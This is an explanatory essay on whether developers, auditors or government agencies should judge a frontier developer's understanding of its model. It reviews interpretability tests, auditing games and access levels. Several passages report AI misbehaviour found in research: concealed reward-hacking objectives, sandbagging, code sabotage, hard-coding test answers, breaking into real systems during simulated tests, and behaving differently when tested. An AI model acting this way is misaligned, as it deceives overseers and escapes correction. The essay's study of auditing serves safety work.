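# Who should judge whether an AI developer understands its model: the developer, an outside auditor or a government agency?

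## What would it mean to judge whether a developer understands its model?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. None of these companies can fully explain how its models work. Some people in the field think a developer should have to show an adequate understanding of a model before deploying it. Adequate understanding means knowing enough about why a model behaves as it does to justify a given use of it. If a law or an industry code required this, the developer itself, an outside auditor or a government agency would have to decide in each case whether the developer had met the requirement.

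### Why developers do not automatically understand what they build

A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for it, and anyone who has the code can find and read those lines. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses this example to contrast ordinary software with AI models. A developer makes a model by choosing a network design, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run, alter and inspect the model. But no engineer chose any particular weight, and the weights come with no description of what each one is for. In VandeHei and Allen's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column for the news site Axios, Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation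 Redwood Research, described the process as "sort of growing" a model. Amodei also compares it to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the water, the light and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape.

The developer has to find out how its model works after training it. Mechanistic interpretability research attempts this by explaining a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. Researchers began with single neurons, small units of the network that become more or less active depending on the input. This mostly failed in language models because most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic's researchers got further with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which finds combinations of neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept, or feature. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model.

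They could also change a feature's strength. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Later they traced circuits, which are chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. This is progress, but Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so 30 million features would cover at most 3 percent of them.

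This kind of work requires white-box access, the ability to examine a model's weights and internal activity. Someone with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary customer does.

### Behaviour, explanation and procedures

A judge could examine how the model behaves, how the developer explains that behaviour, and what procedures the developer followed (which tests it ran, who reviewed the results, whether the reviewer could have stopped the release).

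A model's good behaviour does not show that anyone can explain it. InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that interpretability researchers studied closely in the field's early years. It recognised images well, but many of its neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs, and a famous one responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network without enough neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, and that flaws in the network's design overloaded its later layers, while weak research tools made those layers look even more disordered than they were. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons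 in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and it may be wrong. If it is right, researchers believed a wrong explanation for years, and the network's performance did not reveal the mistake.

A mistake like that does little harm when the model sorts photographs, but it could do a great deal with a frontier model. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model will behave the same way outside it, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's written argument about how dangerous its models are, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

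Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the developer makes this reasoning visible, evaluators can read it and partly learn why a model behaves as it does without examining its weights. This method seems to be getting less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, according to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*. OpenAI has likewise reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, a judge who looked only at behaviour would see steady improvement even as the developer became less able to explain that behaviour.

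Procedures are the easiest of the three to check, since a company can hand over the records, but they are also the most indirect evidence. A developer can run every test it promised, obtain every signature its policy requires, and still not know why the model did well.

### The proposal to make understanding a condition

The case for judging the explanation goes back at least to *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. At the time, companies and outside testers were building their evaluations around behaviour. Hubinger accepted this as a way to measure what a model can do, because a model will have trouble hiding an ability if the developer trains it directly on the task and penalises failure. Behaviour is less reliable evidence of alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A model with other goals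 can act as if it shared theirs, and training won't penalise it for doing so.

Someone who tests for deception therefore faces a capable adversary that is trying not to be caught. Hubinger suspected that detecting deception could be harder than finding a training method that never produces a deceptive model. He also had a political worry, that if "safe" came to mean "passed a behavioural test by an outsider who cannot see inside", it might become nearly impossible to get developers to do anything more about deception.

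Hubinger proposed evaluating the developer instead, by asking whether it understands "what sort of model they got and why they got it". The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside it. It would not prescribe mechanistic interpretability or any other method, partly because the best methods may change and partly because people would more readily accept a requirement that left the method open. But the developer would have to understand its model well enough to catch dangerous failures, and Hubinger was not sure that anyone had ever understood a model that well. The post acknowledges a large gap in the proposal, which is that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood its model. Hubinger considered several possible tests and found none adequate.

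In a 2025 essay, Amodei reached a similar conclusion from the research side. He called ignorance of how such powerful systems work "basically unacceptable" and described the long-run aim of a sort of brain scan for models, which would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. The company's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, though Amodei himself bet strongly that it would take five to ten years.

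But the essay opposed making the scans a legal duty at that stage because it was not clear what a law should require. It proposed instead that governments require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. Each developer would then set its own requirement for understanding its model and judge whether it had met that requirement, while the public could see the practices it published.

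Both men have since moved closer to the question of who does the checking. Hubinger, who proposed evaluating developers' understanding, now works as a reviewer inside a developer, leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team. His 2024 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, introduced the team's work through an internal review mandate in the company's safety policy. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen report, he wrote that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability. This concern is close to the one raised in 2023.

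Amodei's recent proposals put more weight on access for outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Understanding does not appear in the five headings, though an audit could cover it.

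The research has changed direction too. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how models compute. Lindsey, writing for the team in December 2026, says it now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of particular incidents. Hubinger had once floated a roughly similar fallback, requiring developers to explain each failure after it happened. This would work only as long as people could recover from the failures.

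### Why adequate understanding is a standard

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed. According to Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, a legislature that enacts a rule specifies in advance what it will penalise, while one that enacts a standard leaves that decision to a court. Kaplow (1992) points out in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

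"Adequate understanding" is a standard. A legislature could try to turn it into a rule, for instance by requiring a developer to identify 100 million features in a model before release. An inspector could check that number quickly but could not tell from it whether the features still missing were the dangerous ones, and developers would soon learn to produce features to meet the requirement. What counts as adequate also depends on the use. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in a computer science magazine, makes this point about explanations of single decisions. An explanation that is meaningful for a refused loan may not be meaningful for a medical error. The article also warns that a requirement nobody can check will not protect anyone, which is the danger of keeping a standard instead of a rule.

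*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulation of frontier AI in general start mostly with broad principles and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation is conditional on regulators and third parties closely watching how developers comply. Posner's summary of the economics similarly suggests that when a law will apply to few cases, working out a detailed rule may not be worth the cost, provided that the court is good at judging the cases that do arise. There are few frontier developers, so there would be few cases, but it is doubtful that a court could judge them well, because no one yet has a proven method for judging whether a developer understands its model.

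A court applies a standard to Posner's speeding driver after he has acted, whereas a judge of understanding would decide before the model goes into use. But the developer would still have had to guess what the judge would accept, and would already have paid for the training.

Whoever judges whether a developer understands its model has a great deal of power over what the requirement means, because the same legal wording can set different standards depending on who applies it. Suppose that a developer can trace the internal steps behind most of a model's refusals to help with a cyberattack, but cannot explain why the model occasionally does help. The developer's own safety team might call that adequate because they could explain less about the previous model. An auditor would probably compare it with what other developers had shown. A government agency might consider how its decision would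 look after a disaster.

### The candidates and the criteria

Self-certification means that the developer declares that it has met the requirement. A third-party auditor is a body outside the developer and the government that examines the developer and reports a conclusion. It might need accreditation, meaning that a body overseeing auditors has formally recognized it as competent and independent. A government agency would judge with public authority, and a law could let it block a release.

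Expertise, access and independence all matter in choosing between the developer, an outside auditor and a government agency. Expertise is the ability to tell a sound explanation of a model from a weak one. Access covers what the judge can see, from the model's outputs to its weights, its training records and the people who built it. These two criteria favour the developer. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to come up with new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason to want independence, meaning that the judge does not gain or lose by the verdict. A developer that has spent heavily on a model has a stake in the verdict, and an auditor may too if the developer pays its fees and can replace it the next year.

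Resistance to capture is a judge's ability to stay independent over time. A judge is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it judges. This can happen even to an agency that starts with no stake in any company, if it relies on the companies for information or its staff hope to work for them later.

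## By what tests could a judge tell real understanding from a convincing account?

To show that it understands its model, a developer must give the judge an account of how the model works. The account has to be much simpler than the model for anyone to read it, so it will leave things out. The judge must then find out whether the account is true and whether the omissions matter. In 2023, Hubinger looked for a test that could do this and did not find one. Researchers have since tried several, mostly on small models or on models with deliberately planted flaws. A judge could ask the developer to predict what the model will do, change its behaviour by altering its internals, find planted flaws, or prove a limit on how badly the model can perform.

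### Why a plausible explanation is weak evidence

Financial regulators already face a version of this problem. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a regulator overseeing a lender that uses a complex model to predict who will default. The regulator can take in only a simplified description of the model. It could insist on a model simple enough to be fully transparent, such as a formula with ten variables, but the predictions would be less accurate. Or it could allow the complex model and audit the simplified description, but then it would be harder to notice if the lender had skewed the model to serve its own interests.

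Blattner and colleagues' mathematical analysis found that restricting lenders to simple models is worse than allowing complex ones, as long as the distortion a lender would introduce is small compared with the uncertainty about future conditions. But the regulator has to ask for the right description of the model. Most explanation tools are designed to preserve as much information as possible about a model's average behaviour, which they found is generally inefficient. The regulator does better to ask about the errors the lender has a reason to want, such as underestimating the risk of borrowers it would like to approve. If the lender wants to distort the model in only one way, reporting one well-chosen fact about the model can be enough to prevent it.

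A judge of a frontier model could use the same approach but ask about deception or help with cyberattacks instead of typical conversations. This would be harder than a financial regulator's job, because the regulator knows roughly what bias to expect from a lender. The judge would need to consider both the developer's incentives and any aims the model had picked up in training, which might be unknown to everyone.

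An explanation can also look good while describing nothing the model learned. Some of the best evidence for this concerns sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers commonly grade such features automatically. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes it, and then a language model uses the description to try to pick out the words that activate the feature. A high score is supposed to mean that the feature is interpretable.

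Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and then on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies could not produce sensible text, but in many settings their features scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. One possible reason is that language has a lot of structure, which even a random network passes along. The standard score did not capture one difference between the features. In the later layers of a trained model, they responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those of the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few.

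In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 features that they had chosen. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, four autoencoder designs all reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of its variation. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. They found the common features and missed the rare ones, which is a problem for safety work because the behaviour that a judge worries about most is probably rare. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues also tried autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

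Despite these results, sparse autoencoders have helped in some cases, described below. But a law that required developers to find a set number of features would be counting something that can also be found in a random network.

### Predicting what the model will do

A more demanding test is to use the explanation to predict something. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple version in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a closely related one, sometimes with the model's explanation and sometimes without. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate.

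The judge needs to compare predictions of the model's behavior made with and without the explanation, to see how much the explanation adds. A developer who has watched a model for months will often guess right from experience, without understanding why it behaves as it does.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 small language models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten pieces of information but followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third learned to give no explanation. The rest learned to confidently give a false rule that used none of the information that mattered. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others.

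The agent was right about 75 percent of the time when it saw only the ten decisions. Truthful explanations raised its accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, while false ones lowered it from 75 to 73 percent. When explanations were absent or false, giving the agent results from tools that measure how strongly each input influences the output raised its accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Two other interpretability methods, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit. For the most complicated rules, where the models gave no explanation, every method scored between 57 and 61 percent, little better than guessing.

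These were tiny models with artificial rules, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about frontier models. But most of the tools failed even in a favourable setting, with a short rule and ten labelled inputs.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help an evaluator predict a model's answers. Suppose the evaluator already has some of the model's past decisions, its own explanation and a new input. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer, measured in the units of information theory. The tool can then raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2). If the evaluator could have learned the same thing by asking the model, I is zero and the tool adds no accuracy. A tool may therefore perform impressively in a demonstration only because nobody had questioned the model properly.

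The easiest way to fool a prediction test is to use inputs that resemble the ones used to develop the explanation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends changing the conditions so that the proposed mechanism should still work but any shortcut should fail. Earlier researchers did this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models had done well on standard data, partly by relying on patterns of sentence structure, but failed when the test broke those patterns. A judge would want to choose the inputs itself, and only after the developer had committed to its account.

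Behavioral tests would still leave a gap. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one reasons soundly and the other relies on fragile shortcuts. A deceptive model might also behave differently only when it had a real opportunity to do harm, which a judge cannot easily or safely create.

### Changing the model's internals

If a developer knows what a part of the model does, it should be able to change that part and get the effect it predicted. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a simple case. A more precise method is to copy activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose the developer says that the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas. The judge can ask the model the same question about Oakland, copy the activity that supposedly represents the state, and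 insert it into the Dallas run. If the account is right, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento. The score is the share of such tests that produce the predicted answer.

It is hard to decide which activity represents the state, because the information usually spreads across many neurons. Researchers therefore fit a mathematical translation between the network's activity and the steps of the proposed explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this translation may be as complicated as the researcher likes, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm, which makes the test meaningless. They also demonstrated this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is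 Ann. The random models could not do this at all, yet the explanation of how they did it scored 100 percent, because the match came from the translation rather than the models.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, which are too simple for this trick to work. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, so a judge who insisted on linear translations would probably reject some true explanations. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

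A judge could still make cheating harder by fixing the permitted kind of translation in advance and requiring the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model. An explanation that fits the copy equally well is worthless. This check would also have revealed that the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues did as well as fully trained ones on a test of targeted edits, scoring 0.73 against 0.72.

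### Finding flaws that someone else planted

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so it is hard to tell how much an investigation has missed. One test that avoids this problem is to deliberately train a flaw into a model and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it.

The best-known exercise of this kind is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the scoring system used in training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the unsuccessful team had only black-box access, and that access to the weights and training data made success possible.

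The result was encouraging, but it concerned one flaw in one model. A team that has the training data can also search it for the source of the flaw, so finding the flaw does not show that the team could interpret the model itself.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least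 one was correct.

With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used a second AI model to write many texts for the target to continue, and it did not look inside the target. White-box tools, which look inside the target, raised the success rate with some models and lowered it with others. For one model that argued against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8, but two black-box tools reached 15. On the type of model that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

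Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence and still not help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. So a judge would have to test investigators together with their tools. The investigator here was Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the models of late 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

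Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models in a game where auditors looked for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the innocent ones. Harmless habits that the opposing team had trained into the models, such as overusing double negatives, caused false alarms.

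Anthropic has also tried its auditing methods on deliberately misaligned models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists four such exercises. The audits caught the misalignment in all but the latest, in which the model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use did catch this behaviour. The company acknowledges that the 2025 game was its only major exercise in which the trainers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find.

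Investigators can succeed in all these games without being able to explain the model. The best AuditBench tools, for example, used only the model's outputs. Finding planted flaws therefore tests whether someone can catch failures, which is relevant to Hubinger's requirement, but not whether they understand the model.

### How many planted flaws would be enough?

Suppose a team has the same chance p of finding each flaw, and finding one does not affect its chance of finding the next. The probability that it finds all n flaws is then pⁿ. A team with a low p could still get a perfect score by luck, so a cautious judge would rule out only those values of p that make a perfect score less than 5 percent likely. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest value that remains, p = 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95 percent lower bound on the team's detection rate.

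If a team finds ten flaws out of ten, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or about 74 percent. A team that misses a quarter of all flaws would still find ten out of ten almost 6 percent of the time. To support a detection rate of at least 95 percent, a team has to find 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one. A rate of at least 99 percent requires 299 out of 299.

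No published exercise comes close to this. Anthropic's three successes in four exercises give a lower bound of about 25 percent on the success rate, even on the generous assumption that the four were equal trials. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 different behaviours, so an investigator that found all 14 would establish a success rate of at least about 81 percent. Each new flaw also requires training another model, which is cheap for a small model but could become expensive for a frontier one.

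Money could solve that problem. A deeper problem is that the calculation treats the planted flaws as a random sample of the flaws that matter. A pollster can draw names at random from a list of voters, but no such list exists for natural flaws, so the people who plant flaws choose ones they can think of and know how to train into a model.

Suppose a team finds 95 percent of flaws of the planted kind, but only 20 percent of flaws that arise gradually in ordinary training. If a model's natural flaws are split evenly between the two kinds, the team will find 57.5 percent of them. Planting more flaws of the first kind would only make the judge more confident in the 95 percent figure, which is too high for natural flaws.

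Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of it, which may make planted flaws easier to find. Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to hide its abilities may instead produce a flaw that is better hidden than one that arises by accident. A judge does not know which effect is larger for the model it is assessing.

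Auditors have already missed a serious natural flaw. In 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic concluded in September that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. After the incidents, it added tests for this behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which should help to catch the same flaw if it recurs.

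### Proving a bound on performance

A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the developer's account, since the judge could check each step. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this approach on 151 very small models. Each model received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove exactly how accurate a model is by running it on all of them, which requires no understanding of how the model works.

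Someone who understands the model can skip most of these cases. The researchers used mechanistic interpretability and found that the models gave more weight to larger numbers, then copied the number with the most weight. If that is right, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and many inputs are so similar that one check covers them all, which shortens the proof. But where the explanation leaves something out or is only approximate, the proof has to allow for the worst case, so it guarantees a lower accuracy.

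| Proof | Approximate computation | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Try every input | 141 trillion operations | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million operations | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million operations | 70.2% |

The test therefore measures both the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee. A short proof with a strong guarantee is hard to get without real understanding. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof and found that shorter proofs generally left less of the model unexplained. When they held the length roughly fixed, explanations that matched the model more closely gave stronger guarantees. A vague account of the model would give a guarantee close to zero. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity.

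This is the hardest of the four tests to fool and the furthest from practical use. The models that Gross and colleagues studied had one layer and lacked standard components of modern language models. Each simplification the researchers made was nearly right, but when they simplified several parts of a model at once, the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Even in these simple models, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem would presumably be much worse in a frontier model, which has far more parts where errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead of the worst case, but the judge would then lose the certainty that made a proof attractive.

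A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do, such as "output the largest number". Nobody has written a comparable definition of "do not deceive the user", and better mathematics might not remove this limit.

### What interpretability contributed to safety decisions in 2026

Anthropic does not make a model's release depend on any of these tests. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on alignment tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and experience with earlier models. It described its interpretability-based investigation of recent models as "limited" and treated the results as further reassurance.

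Anthropic's researchers used interpretability for one specific purpose, to check the behavioural tests. They suppressed internal activity associated with the model's awareness of being tested and looked at whether it then behaved worse. It became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is useful evidence against the worry that the model behaved well only because it was being tested. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that did so, and did not use it in its most realistic audits. Its main protection against such behaviour was to watch the model do real work inside the company.

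Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, also summarises alignment in terms of "tests of its behavior". So in both documents, the case for release depended much more on what the model did than on an explanation of why.

### What the missing test means for each judge

Without an agreed test, a developer that certified itself would also choose how it was tested. It could pick inputs that resemble those it has already studied, a translation flexible enough to fit its theory, or planted flaws of the kind its tools were built to find. It could do so in good faith, just as the researchers who first trusted the standard scores for sparse autoencoders were not trying to mislead anyone.

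Nobody could say what a third-party auditor ought to be competent at. An accreditation body could check the auditor's staff and finances but would have no accepted way to check whether the auditor's method worked. Two capable auditors might use different tests on the same model and disagree, and a developer free to choose between them would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

A government agency could impose a test by law, but this would not make the test valid. If the agency blocked a release, it might have to defend the decision in court against a company that knew the model far better. The public could not easily tell whether a developer whose release was approved had understood its model or merely persuaded the agency. The agency would be tempted to rely on behavioural tests and records of procedure, and requiring developers to understand their models would then add little.

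Outside judges have one advantage that needs no new science. They can keep their test inputs and planted flaws secret until the developer has committed to an account of how its model works. A developer could imitate this by having one team set the test for another, but both teams would work for the company that wants to release the model.

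## How much access to a model does a judge need?

When an outside judge tests a company's model over the internet, the model runs on the company's computers, so the company can read the judge's questions. Keeping a test secret therefore requires a special arrangement. Most tests of an explanation also require access to the model's internal activity, because a judge who receives only text cannot copy activity from one run of the model into another. Developers have rarely given outsiders this access, and some of their reasons are good.

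### What each kind of access allows

A judge who sees only a model's outputs can compare the developer's predictions with what the model does, and can look for planted flaws by talking to it. How much the judge learns depends partly on the version of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the version on public sale may have filters that hide what the model can do, and usage limits that stop a judge from collecting enough answers. A judge can learn more from a version without safeguards, and from the model's written reasoning.

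The next level of access is to output probabilities, which a language model assigns to every possible next word before it picks one. A judge who can see them can calculate how likely a particular answer is, instead of asking the same question thousands of times and counting. Tests then take less computation and are more precise, but they don't explain why the model assigns that probability.

Internal activity is the set of numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. A judge who can read this activity can run a sparse autoencoder on it or look for signs that the model has detected a test. A judge who may also change the activity can make swaps like the one between the Oakland and Dallas questions. Partial access to a model's workings, including its output probabilities, is usually called grey-box access.

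Access to the weights lets a judge trace circuits, attempt a proof of performance, or repeat an analysis on a randomised copy of the model. The judge can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing.

Permission to retrain the model is useful to a judge because the developer may have taught it to refuse dangerous requests without removing its ability to carry them out. Researchers have undone such training almost completely by retraining models on a small number of harmful examples. The judge could also train flaws into copies of the model and see whether the developer's investigators found them.

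Hubinger wanted developers to know why they got the model they got, and much of the evidence for that is in the training data and records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The drawing looked impressive, but the model might have trained on the many similar drawings of animals that people had posted online. Without searching the training data, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the ability is new.

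The records also include earlier versions of the model and the rewards used to train it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It wants third parties to also examine the training run, including how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

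Interviews with staff can show whether a company follows its written procedures. They matter more for judging whether a developer understands its model than for an ordinary test of the model, because the staff are the ones who are supposed to understand it. A judge could ask researchers separately to explain the same behaviour, or to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. If their answers conflict, the company's official explanation may reflect only the view of whoever wrote the report.

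### The case against relying on outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need deeper access to models. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked with black-box access and little more than summary documents. A model can receive far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so an auditor who sees only outputs can find failures but cannot rule out others. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

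White-box methods could supply some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model adjusts its answers to match what conservative and liberal users want to hear. The auditor could read many conversations and find no sign of this. But if no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers to them.

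This example shows what access could achieve, but it will rarely be so simple. A capable language model will almost certainly represent a user's politics internally when the user mentions them. The auditor would then learn only that flattery was possible, and would still have to find out whether it happened.

The argument that more access allows stronger attacks is better supported. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by using the weights of an open model, then trying the attacks on the closed one. Casper and colleagues also recommend what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documents, code, data and internal test results, partly because it helps auditors decide where to look.

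Casper and colleagues worried that black-box audits would become the norm because they came first. In 2021, Google had lobbied the European Union against direct access to source code, claiming there would always be better methods, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. But their own case is mostly a survey of which techniques each level of access permits, and a technique can be available without helping much. In the AuditBench experiments, for instance, the best tool used only the model's outputs.

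### What access was worth in three experiments

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor benefits from access, data and computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network they trained to do the audit using the information available at a given level of access. They varied how far into the audited model the probe's access reached, how many queries it got, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times.

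| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Adjustable numbers in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

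For the first two tasks, access began with the classifier's decision and expanded to the raw score behind it, then to three internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. For the third task, access began with the text of the reply and expanded to word probabilities and internal activity at six depths.

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A gap of 1 would mean that the model predicted yes for everyone in one group and no for everyone in the other. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access typically reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

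The second task simulated a developer that cheats by secretly running the model on a different input from the one the auditor sent and reporting that result. Goyal and colleagues made the substitute as similar as possible to the real query while still reversing the model's decision. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means always rating a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

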